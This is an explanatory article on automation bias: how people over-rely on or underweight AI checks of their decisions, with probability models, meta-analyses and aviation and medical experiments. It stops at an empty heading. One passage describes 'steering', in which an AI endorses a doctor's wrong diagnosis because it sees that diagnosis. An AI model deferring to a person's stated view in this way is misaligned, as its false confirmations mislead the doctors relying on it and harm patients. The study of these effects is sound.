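# Automation bias and the reliability of AI checks on professional decisions

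## What automation bias is, and how an AI can check a person's decision

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the available evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying airline pilots, whose cockpits had more and more computers that flew the aircraft and monitored it for faults. Researchers have since found it in medicine and other work that uses decision aids. It bears directly on a newer use of AI, checking decisions that professionals have made. Such a check can catch a mistake, but it can also approve one, and a doctor who has an AI's approval may stop looking for errors.

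Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor diagnoses a strained muscle, but the real cause is a blood clot in her lung. The signs are in her record: a fast pulse, a low oxygen reading, and a nurse's note about a long flight the week before. An AI system takes the record and the diagnosis as input and returns a confirmation or an objection. This is AI validation, an AI's check of a decision a person has already made.

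If the AI objects and the doctor orders a scan, the check has worked. If the AI agrees that the muscle is strained, it has given a false confirmation, which is agreement with a wrong decision. If the muscle really were strained and the pulse and oxygen were normal, an objection from the AI would be a false objection, and it might put the patient through a scan she does not need.

The doctor's own errors can be commission errors or omission errors. A commission error means following wrong automated advice although other available information contradicts it. The doctor commits one by giving up a correct diagnosis of a strained muscle after a false objection, despite normal readings on the screen, or by relying on a false confirmation when the nurse's note points to a clot. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. If the hospital's AI displays a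 message only when it finds a fault, and displays nothing about the clot, the doctor makes an omission error by taking the lack of a message as clearance and sending the woman home. The doctor makes the same mistake about the same patient after a false confirmation, so the type of error depends partly on how the designers chose to display the AI's findings.

Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects or ignores correct AI output, such as when a doctor dismisses an AI's correct warning of a possible clot. A remedy that makes doctors more sceptical of AI can reduce commission errors but increase under-reliance, so a study that counts only one of them cannot show whether the check helped.

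Steering is a change in the AI's judgement caused by seeing the person's judgement. An AI that would have flagged a clot from the pulse, the oxygen level and the flight may instead endorse the strained muscle if it also sees the doctor's diagnosis. Its agreement is then partly a result of the doctor's opinion.

### What counts as automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count a mistake made with a computer's help as automation bias only if there was evidence against the computer's output. On their account, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly contradict it may be showing the bias, but a pilot who follows it with no sign of trouble is not. Someone with the expertise of the role must also have been able to recognise the contradiction by making a full effort. If a nurse's note contradicting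 the computer is in a separate system that takes ten minutes to open, and forty patients are waiting, a doctor's failure to read it falls outside the definition, and the remedy is to change the staffing or software.

They also exclude people who comply to protect themselves. Physicians who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, risk being marked as "overprescribers", so they may follow it without trusting it. These boundaries are easier to apply in a laboratory than in a hospital. An experimenter plants the contrary evidence and knows it was there, but after a real error someone has to reconstruct what the doctor could have seen.

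Complacency is closely related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, define it as poorer detection of a system's malfunctions under automation than under manual control. Complacency therefore concerns how people monitor the system, while automation bias concerns how they decide about the case. A doctor is complacent if she no longer notices that the AI has stopped receiving blood results, but she shows automation bias if she discharges a patient because the AI agreed, despite a low oxygen reading in plain view. The two overlap in practice because many omission errors begin with a lapse in monitoring, and Parasuraman and Manzey trace both to too much trust in the system.

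Anchoring is the influence of the first figure or idea a person encounters on their later judgement. A colleague's guess can anchor a doctor as well as a computer's can, whereas automation bias depends on the source being automated. When a doctor sees an AI's diagnosis before examining the patient, both effects may be at work. To separate them, an experimenter has to give other doctors the same advice at the same point but attribute it to a human adviser.

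Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and overvalue evidence for what one already believes. It draws doctors towards their own diagnosis, whereas automation bias draws them towards the AI's. When the AI disagrees with the doctor, the two biases conflict, and confirmation bias can lead to under-reliance on the AI. When the AI agrees, both biases favour the doctor's diagnosis. A doctor who keeps a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirms it might have kept it anyway, so only a comparison with doctors who received no confirmation can show the AI's effect.

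### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence, as when a doctor sends the woman home after a false confirmation without opening the nurse's note. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence and overrides it, as when the doctor reads the note, suspects a clot, and goes with the AI anyway. They see the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as deference, in which the person gives the system's judgement more credit than their own simply because it comes from the system.

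The distinction rests on two explanations of why people follow wrong advice. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues held that people use the automated cue as a shortcut to save effort, which fits the doctor who leaves the note unopened. Other researchers blame overtrust, an exaggerated belief in what the system can do, which fits the doctor who opens it. The two explanations may hold under different conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice when all the relevant data were easy to see, but predicted it only weakly when people had to retrieve them. If that is right, placing the nurse's note beside the AI's verdict would help the first doctor but do little for the second.

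Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate weak automation bias with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated electronic prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no decision support. The experimenters partly attributed this to students looking up less of the information that could have shown that the advice was wrong.

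Their example of strong automation bias is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the pathologists abandoned their independent assessment for the AI's. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Only the 38 worse estimates, about 7% of the 560, count as automation bias.

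A sceptic can object that nobody controlled for how confident the pathologists were, and that an unsure pathologist who defers to a good system is behaving sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is well placed depends on how reliable the system is, whatever the user's confidence. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was built on data with too few gig workers. The officer judges a gig worker creditworthy, without much confidence, but defers to the system's "high risk" label because the system has generally done well. They argue that this is bias because the officer had good reason to distrust the system on this applicant.

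The loan officer is a convincing case of automation bias, but the pathologists' 38 harmful switches are called automation bias only because they turned out badly. Someone who always follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time will be wrong 10% of the time, even without bias. An excess of harmful switches over helpful ones is better evidence of misplaced trust than any single switch, but the difference here, 38 harmful to 29 helpful, could easily have arisen by chance.

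Stronger support comes from a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those given AI-labelled advice to cooperate. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. The people who followed the AI-labelled advice acted against a view they had already formed, and anchoring alone would not explain why the AI label had more influence than the human one.

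### The arrangements

The evidence on AI checks compares several ways of bringing a person's judgement and an AI's together.

| Arrangement | How it works | In the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | The person sees the AI's judgement before forming their own | "Possible clot" is on the screen when the doctor opens the record |
| Decide-first | The person records a judgement before seeing the AI's | The doctor enters "strained muscle", and then the AI's view appears |
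| Passive support | The AI stays silent unless it finds a problem or the person asks | A message appears only if the AI disputes "strained muscle" |
| Active support | The AI puts its own judgement before the person on every case | Every patient's record shows an AI diagnosis, whether or not it matches the doctor's |
| Review with power to overrule | The result of the check replaces the decision | The AI's finding triggers the scan, whatever the doctor thinks |

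Advice-first and decide-first differ in whether the AI or the doctor judges first, while passive and active support differ in how often the AI's judgement appears, so a hospital can combine them. For instance, doctors could decide first and see only the AI's objections. AI validation needs a decision to check, so it fits naturally with decide-first, though a doctor who expects a check may decide less carefully. Review with power to overrule takes the final choice away from the doctor, who can then no longer wrongly give way to the AI or wrongly ignore it. However, the AI's mistakes reach the patient unless somebody else can stop them.

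The words "active" and "passive" have conflicting meanings in the literature. In medical informatics, the study of computing in health care, active decision support usually means alerts that appear unrequested, and passive support means help that the clinician has to ask for. A warning that pops up only for a dangerous prescription is active in that sense. Other authors apply the words to the user, who is active when working through the case and passive when merely receiving an answer. From here on, the words describe only how often the AI shows its judgement. The pop-up warning is therefore passive support, because the AI shows nothing for every other prescription.

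### Origins

Concern about how well people supervise machines is older than the term "automation bias". In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched for trouble. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge observed that making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

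A deeper difficulty is that the computer was installed because it does the job better than the operator. The operator cannot follow its calculations in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why the operator's verdict should prevail over the computer's. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. Operators who only watch also lose the skills they would need to step in, because they get no practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that unskilled supervisors would not understand what they were seeing or know what to look for.

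AI validation reverses this arrangement, with the machine monitoring the person. But the doctor still has to judge the machine's output, and is then back in the position of Bainbridge's operator. Bainbridge also considered machine checks on human error, and advised that in most cases they should test the effects of an action rather than how the operator arrived at it, because testing effects requires no assumptions about the operator's strategy. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aiding, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

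Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, coined the term "automation bias". People in their experiments with simulated flight tasks made both omission and commission errors. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, defined commission errors to include both failing to verify a directive and following one despite contrary indications. The report also described studies that displayed automated and other information equally prominently, to find out whether people overlook the other information or discount it, a distinction now marked by the weak and strong labels.

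Medicine had meanwhile produced the first programs built to check a decision. Most medical decision aids followed what van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, calls the consultation model, in which the program takes in patient data and generates advice. In the critiquing model, the physician also submits an intended decision, and the program agrees or suggests alternatives. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, presented ATTENDING, which critiqued a physician's plan for anaesthesia by discussing its risks and the trade-offs between them. It was already in experimental use for teaching trainees. In the same year, Langlotz and Shortliffe described adapting ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment, to critique physicians' plans.

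Early arguments for critiquing relied heavily on what doctors would accept. The journal article *ATTENDING* contrasts the system with programs that in effect try to tell a physician what to do, and suggests that a critique may be more acceptable in the clinic. Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, added that several plans may be acceptable for the same patient, so a program that insists on its own solution will object to good doctors' decisions. When expert judges compared the care that 97 trauma patients had received with plans from the TraumAID program, they rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and the program's plans unacceptable in 4. A critiquing program with that record could prevent some errors, but in a few cases it would base its criticism on a bad plan of its own.

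Gertner designed TraumAID's critiquing module to respond only when it detected a significant problem, to limit interruptions. The design treats a physician who enters a set of actions as implicitly asking whether the plan is acceptable. A physician who gets no reply can easily take the silence as approval, even when the program has missed a problem.

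## How much a confirmation or an objection should count

A physician who takes an AI's silence as approval treats that silence as evidence that the plan is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI misses a wrong decision and how often it disputes a right one. For a decision with two possible answers, such as whether to scan a patient for a blood clot, the physician can use simple probability to work out how much a confirmation or an objection should change their confidence in the decision.

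### A check on 1,000 decisions

Let h be the share of decisions that the person gets wrong before the check. The AI disputes a share s of these wrong decisions and a share f of the right ones, so a good check has a high s and a low f. Out of all decisions, h(1 − s) are wrong and confirmed, and (1 − h)(1 − f) are right and confirmed. Dividing the wrong confirmations by all confirmations gives the chance that a confirmed decision is wrong:

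P(wrong given confirmed) = h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

Suppose doctors make 1,000 decisions and get 10% of them wrong, and the AI disputes 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones.

| | AI confirms | AI objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Decision is right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 875 confirmed decisions (2.3%) are wrong, compared with 10% of decisions before the check. Of the 125 objections, 80 are right. In the other 45 (36%), the doctor's decision was correct.

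The number of errors left at the end also depends on how the person responds. Let a1 be the share of true objections that the person accepts and a0 the share of false ones, and suppose that confirmed decisions stand. That seems realistic: Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, describe a study of ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it. The person then keeps the confirmed mistakes, keeps the mistakes for which they reject a true objection, and makes a new one whenever they accept a false objection:

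Final error rate = h(1 − s·a1) + (1 − h)·f·a0

A doctor who accepts every objection ends with 65 errors instead of 100. The AI confirmed 20 of these, and she introduced the other 45 by changing correct decisions. Even if she could tell true objections from false ones perfectly, she would still end with 20 errors, because the AI never objects to those decisions.

The check reduces errors if the objections the person accepts are right more often than wrong. Doing better than the AI alone is harder, because the objections the person rejects must also be wrong more often than right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone exactly when both conditions hold, provided the person keeps every decision the AI confirms.

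The formula weights all errors equally, although a missed clot is far worse than an unnecessary scan. It also works only when there are two possible answers. With ten possible diagnoses, a doctor can accept a correct objection and still replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

By the same figures, an objection is 16 times as likely when the decision is wrong (80%) as when it is right (5%), so it multiplies the odds of a mistake by 16. A doctor who was 99% sure beforehand should be about 86% sure after an objection, which may not be sure enough to send home a patient who might have a clot. This assumes that the AI performs as well on the cases she is sure about as on the rest.

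### If the person takes less care

A doctor who knows that an AI will check her work may examine patients less thoroughly. Suppose h rises from 10% to 20% while s and f stay the same. The AI now confirms 800 decisions, of which 40 (5%) are wrong, more than twice the earlier share.

If the doctor accepts every objection, she ends with 80 errors, which is still better than 100. If she instead accepts 60% of the true objections and 20% of the false ones, she makes 112 errors. She would have made 61 with the same acceptance rates at her old level of care, and fewer than 112 by working carefully without AI. At these acceptance rates, the check stops helping once h passes about 18%.

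A higher s could offset some of this, since an AI may spot careless slips more easily than mistakes on hard cases. But a doctor who skimmed the record the first time is in a poor position to judge an objection. Only observation can show how much less careful people are when they know their work will be reviewed.

### Errors that the AI shares with the person

If the AI tends to fail on the same patients as the careful doctors, whose error rate is 10%, it might catch only 40% of their mistakes while f stays at 5%. It would then confirm 60 wrong decisions, and 6.6% of its confirmations would be wrong. Of its 85 objections, 40 would be true and 45 false, so accepting all of them would leave 105 errors, more than the 100 with no check. A doctor who accepted 60% of the true objections and 20% of the false ones would still reduce the total to 85.

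Someone who accepts every objection ends up with the AI's answers, and therefore its error rate, so only the AI's overall accuracy matters to them. For someone who weighs the objections, how often the AI makes the same errors they do can matter more, as a comparison of two AIs checking the same 1,000 decisions shows.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own errors | 65 | 100 |
| Errors shared with the doctors | 60 | 20 |
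| True objections | 40 | 80 |
| False objections | 5 | 80 |
| Final errors if doctors accept every objection | 65 | 100 |
| Final errors if doctors accept 90% of true and 20% of false objections | 65 | 44 |

AI B is the better check for doctors who can judge objections well, even though it is less accurate and half of its objections are mistaken. These doctors can reject a false objection, but they can't act on one that is never raised. The advantage would shrink if 80 false objections wore them down and they began to dismiss the true ones too. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) similarly argue to hospitals choosing an AI that, of two models that are both 90% accurate, one may repeat the clinicians' errors while the other catches them.

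A correlation coefficient, ρ, measures the overlap, with zero meaning that the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relation for two AI models judging the same false claims, and the algebra is the same for a person and an AI. If e is the AI's error rate, then

Share of cases both get wrong = h·e + ρ√[h(1 − h)·e(1 − e)]

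If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and on 5% when the more accurate judge errs only on cases the other also gets wrong. False confirmations can therefore vary tenfold with no change in either judge's accuracy. The errors in the example with s = 80% are already somewhat correlated, at 0.18, since independent errors would have produced about 7 shared mistakes instead of 20. With s = 40%, the correlation is 0.54.

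### How much people and AI overlap in practice

Some overlap is likely because some cases are hard for any judge. Amoei and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 independently written versions of a program. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors. If the person's answer sways the model, s can fall further.

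The measured overlap between human and AI errors varies a good deal from task to task. On a set of AI safety questions, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human panels and those of an AI, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people and AI also tended to err in the same direction when forecasting, and that prompting the AI to reason differently from people did not reliably change this. But in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), an AI and a majority of experts were both wrong on 20 of 89 management research pitches, close to the about 19 expected if their errors were independent.

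Campagner and colleagues provide counts for seven decide-first clinical tasks. The counts yield every quantity in the formulas.

| Task | h | s | f | Confirmations that were wrong | a1 | a0 | AI's own errors | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 24% | 77% | 19% | 8% | 16% | 9% | 20% | 23% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 41% | 51% | 17% | 29% | 41% | 14% | 30% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 21% | 77% | 22% | 7% | 81% | 10% | 22% | 12% |
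| Endoscopy, bleeding | 27% | 74% | 13% | 10% | 37% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 22% | 54% | 11% | 13% | 34% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 17% | 69% | 18% | 7% | 34% | 22% | 20% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 23% | 44% | 18% | 17% | 77% | 36% | 27% | 20% |

The clinicians made fewer errors with the AI than without it in all seven tasks. A confirmation was much less reliable in some tasks than in others, and on the heart tracings 29% of confirmations were wrong. Five tasks used a simulated AI, so only the other two, spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, show how much clinicians' errors overlap with a real AI's. On the X-rays, clinicians and AI were both wrong in 14 of 288 readings, about as many as expected if their errors were independent. On the colorectal lesions, they were both wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 readings, twice as many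 as expected.

In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, accepting every objection would have left fewer errors than the clinicians did. The clinicians rejected between 59% and 84% of the true objections in those tasks, which suggests that they overrode the AI too often. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead describe the result as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

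A hospital can measure how often its clinicians and an AI are wrong on the same cases by recording clinicians' unaided decisions, running the AI on the same information, and comparing both with a reference standard. In an example from Amoei and colleagues, a 1,000-case audit shows only the clinician wrong in 8% of cases, only the AI in 6%, and both in 1.5%. That is about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent, and they suggest that a hospital might reject an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate. But at these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits, because shared errors are too rare to measure precisely. The threshold is also questionable because only 15 of the 860 confirmations in the example (1.7%) are wrong, so a hospital might reasonably want this AI even though it fails the test.

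Accuracy still matters, partly because a more accurate AI makes fewer errors that another checker could also make. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activations of AI models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

### Treating the AI as an independent opinion

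A person who ignores the overlap between their own errors and the AI's will trust its confirmations too much. The AI that catches 40% of the doctors' mistakes is wrong on 10.5% of all cases. A doctor who knows this figure and assumes that the AI's errors are independent of hers would put the chance that she is wrong after a confirmation at 1.3%, when it is actually 6.6%. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating evidence as independent when it shares a source. If the same blurred scan misled both the doctor and the AI, the AI's agreement adds very little.

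*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that looked for this mistake in 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of disease, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

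The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its output moved their estimates towards it, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer per case. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, did make them more accurate. The effect of the AI's output varied by case. It improved accuracy when the AI was confident that disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. It also reduced accuracy when radiologists working alone would have confidently, and usually correctly, ruled disease out.

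To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their estimates. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give both the AI's evidence and their own a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's 0.26. At a weight of 0.26, an AI finding that should multiply the odds of disease by 16 only about doubles them. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of what they had seen themselves.

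Underweighting alone would not explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts her estimate too little in the right direction still improves it. Correlation neglect can make her adjust it in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees a suspicious shadow, and the AI, reading the same image, puts the probability of disease at 30%. If few patients have the disease, 30% looks like new evidence for it, and she raises her estimate. But with such a shadow in the image, the AI would usually give a higher figure if the disease were present, so she should lower her estimate. On average, the radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, even though combining it correctly with their own reading would have lowered them.

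The experiment has limits as evidence about AI validation. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019, and it gave its own probabilities instead of a verdict on the radiologist's decision. The five experts who set the standard worked from the same X-rays as the participants, so a mistake both groups made would have counted as correct. However, the results held up under several other ways of setting the standard.

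Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out in theory when correlation neglect makes advice harmful. They divide the effect of an AI's advice into the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge and the loss from combining the two badly. When the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, even a person who neglects correlation gains. With moderate overlap, the person counts the shared evidence twice, which makes decisions worse unless the AI is strong enough to compensate. With heavy overlap, the person should decide without the AI until it is good enough to decide alone. Better AI does not remove the problem in their model, because the overlap stays roughly constant as long as the AI draws on the same pool of information. This suggests giving the AI information the doctor has not used, such as old records she has no time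 to read.

### Results across many experiments

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from meta-analyses. One of these, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that, in the second comparison, the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23.

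The combination of person and AI beat both when the person was the more accurate of the two, but fell short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and reached 69% with the AI, less than the AI by itself. At classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which in the notation above means a high a1 and a low a0. The seven clinical tasks fit this, since clinicians with the AI made fewer errors than the AI alone only where they had already been at least as accurate as the AI.

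*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) follows up the earlier analysis and covers generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern was similar. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The human audits of the agents' work were also small. Both analyses pool many kinds of collaboration, so they do not isolate the effect of a confirmation or an objection.

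These averages could support letting a strong AI overrule people. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes the losses to people underestimating the AI and feeling a need to contribute, but it does not recommend removing them. The radiologists' use of clinical history is a good reason to keep them involved, since accepting every one of the AI's objections would lose that information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output, unless radiologists can learn to combine that output with their own judgment.

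It is uncertain whether people can learn this, partly because most experiments never gave them the chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most studies lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better results, though the comparison is tentative because the studies differed in other ways. Such feedback is hard to get in an emergency department, where a doctor who sends a patient home after a false confirmation may never learn that the patient had a clot.

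## Experiments that make the automation wrong on purpose

Doctors seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong, so records of ordinary work are little help in measuring how often an AI misled them. Experimenters instead give people an aid that is usually right, make it fail on cases chosen in advance, and provide enough other information for people to notice the failure. Because the experimenters know the right answer to every case, they can count how many people follow the aid when it is wrong. The stronger experiments also have a group work through the same cases without the aid, since people make some mistakes anyway and only the additional ones are an effect of the automation.

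### The simulated cockpit

The best-known example is an experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students used a joystick in a simplified flight simulator to keep a symbol on a moving target. This took most of their attention, but they also had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft reached a marked point on the map. There were 100 such events. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

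Students missed an average of 0.18 of the six silent events without the aid and 2.44 with it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. Yet the aided group did better over all 100 events.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
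| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on events where it worked and about 6 fewer on events where it failed. At those rates, the gains and losses would cancel out if the aid failed on about one event in five. That estimate is rough, since people would probably watch the gauges more closely if the aid failed so often.

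The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were right when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Those who followed more wrong directives were more likely to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.66). The students answered these questions after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than a belief that led them to do it.

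Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. The article suggests that self-doubt may contribute, because pilots who have not been following events closely may assume they have missed something. Leaving a burning engine running may also be far more dangerous than shutting down a healthy one, so a pilot could obey the message without being convinced by it.

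### A second person, training and accountability

Skitka tested whether having two people watch the automation reduces errors, and found that pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. The experiment had 144 participants. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped to monitor the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The second student could rely on the same aid, or on the first student.

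Training had a limited effect. Students told that they could check the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors. One possible reason is that a directive can prompt a person to check it, but nothing prompts a check when the aid misses a problem. To catch those misses, a student has to keep monitoring everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to save.

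The results on accountability conflict. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) presented accountability as a remedy after a series of studies with two groups of participants. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable and not others, and found no significant difference in performance. In a post hoc analysis, pilots who felt more accountable performed better, but this may only be because conscientious pilots are both more careful and more likely to feel accountable. If so, a hospital that declares its doctors responsible for whatever the AI approves may not get them to check more.

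### Three routes to a commission error

The simulator recorded which buttons the students pressed but not whether they had read the gauges before following the aid. The studies mentioned earlier, in which Skitka gave both sources equal prominence, used written scenarios to find out. In one, 70 students imagined a damaged aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the case, each stating how often the computer and the gauges were right.

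On average, the students showed no preference for the computer. They chose whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equal. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from a failure to check. But some students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges, so the average obscures those who would discount contrary evidence. The scenarios also gave students exact reliability figures, which a doctor or pilot rarely has.

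In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify it and order the right repair. The readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the computer's log showed which ones each student had opened.

In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid that diagnosed the faults, and 14 worked without one. The experimenters told the aided students to check each diagnosis before acting on it. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) accepted it, whereas 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly.

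Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to recognize the error. They spent no longer on those readings than they had when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit.

To find out what such students had taken in, Manzey and colleagues repeated the task with 88 others and stopped the simulation as soon as each had responded to a wrong diagnosis. They then asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had accepted the diagnosis, by three different routes:

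- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them but could not report them correctly. Three of these remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had actually been much lower.
- One reported the contradictory readings correctly, had followed the aid anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

Manzey and colleagues call the second route "looking-but-not-seeing". Faulty memory could also produce the same result, if a student read the figure correctly but later misremembered it because of the diagnosis. But only 4 of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis failed to recall the readings, so poor memory in general is an unlikely explanation. The experiment shows that all three routes exist, but with only 11 errors in total, it provides little evidence of how common each one is.

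Looking without seeing is not clearly either weak or strong automation bias. In the chest-pain case, the doctor would open the nurse's note after the AI had agreed with her and look at the line about the long flight without taking it in. The hospital's computer would record that she had read the note, so an audit that counted opened documents would overestimate how much checking was done.

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen a failure. The students who saw the early failure slowly regained trust in the aid as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check it. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% in a comparison group without the early failure. All the students had heard beforehand that the aid could be wrong, so seeing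 it fail seems to have made them more careful than the warning alone did. Whether the effect would last for months is unknown, because the longest sessions took only a few hours.

### Wrong advice in medicine

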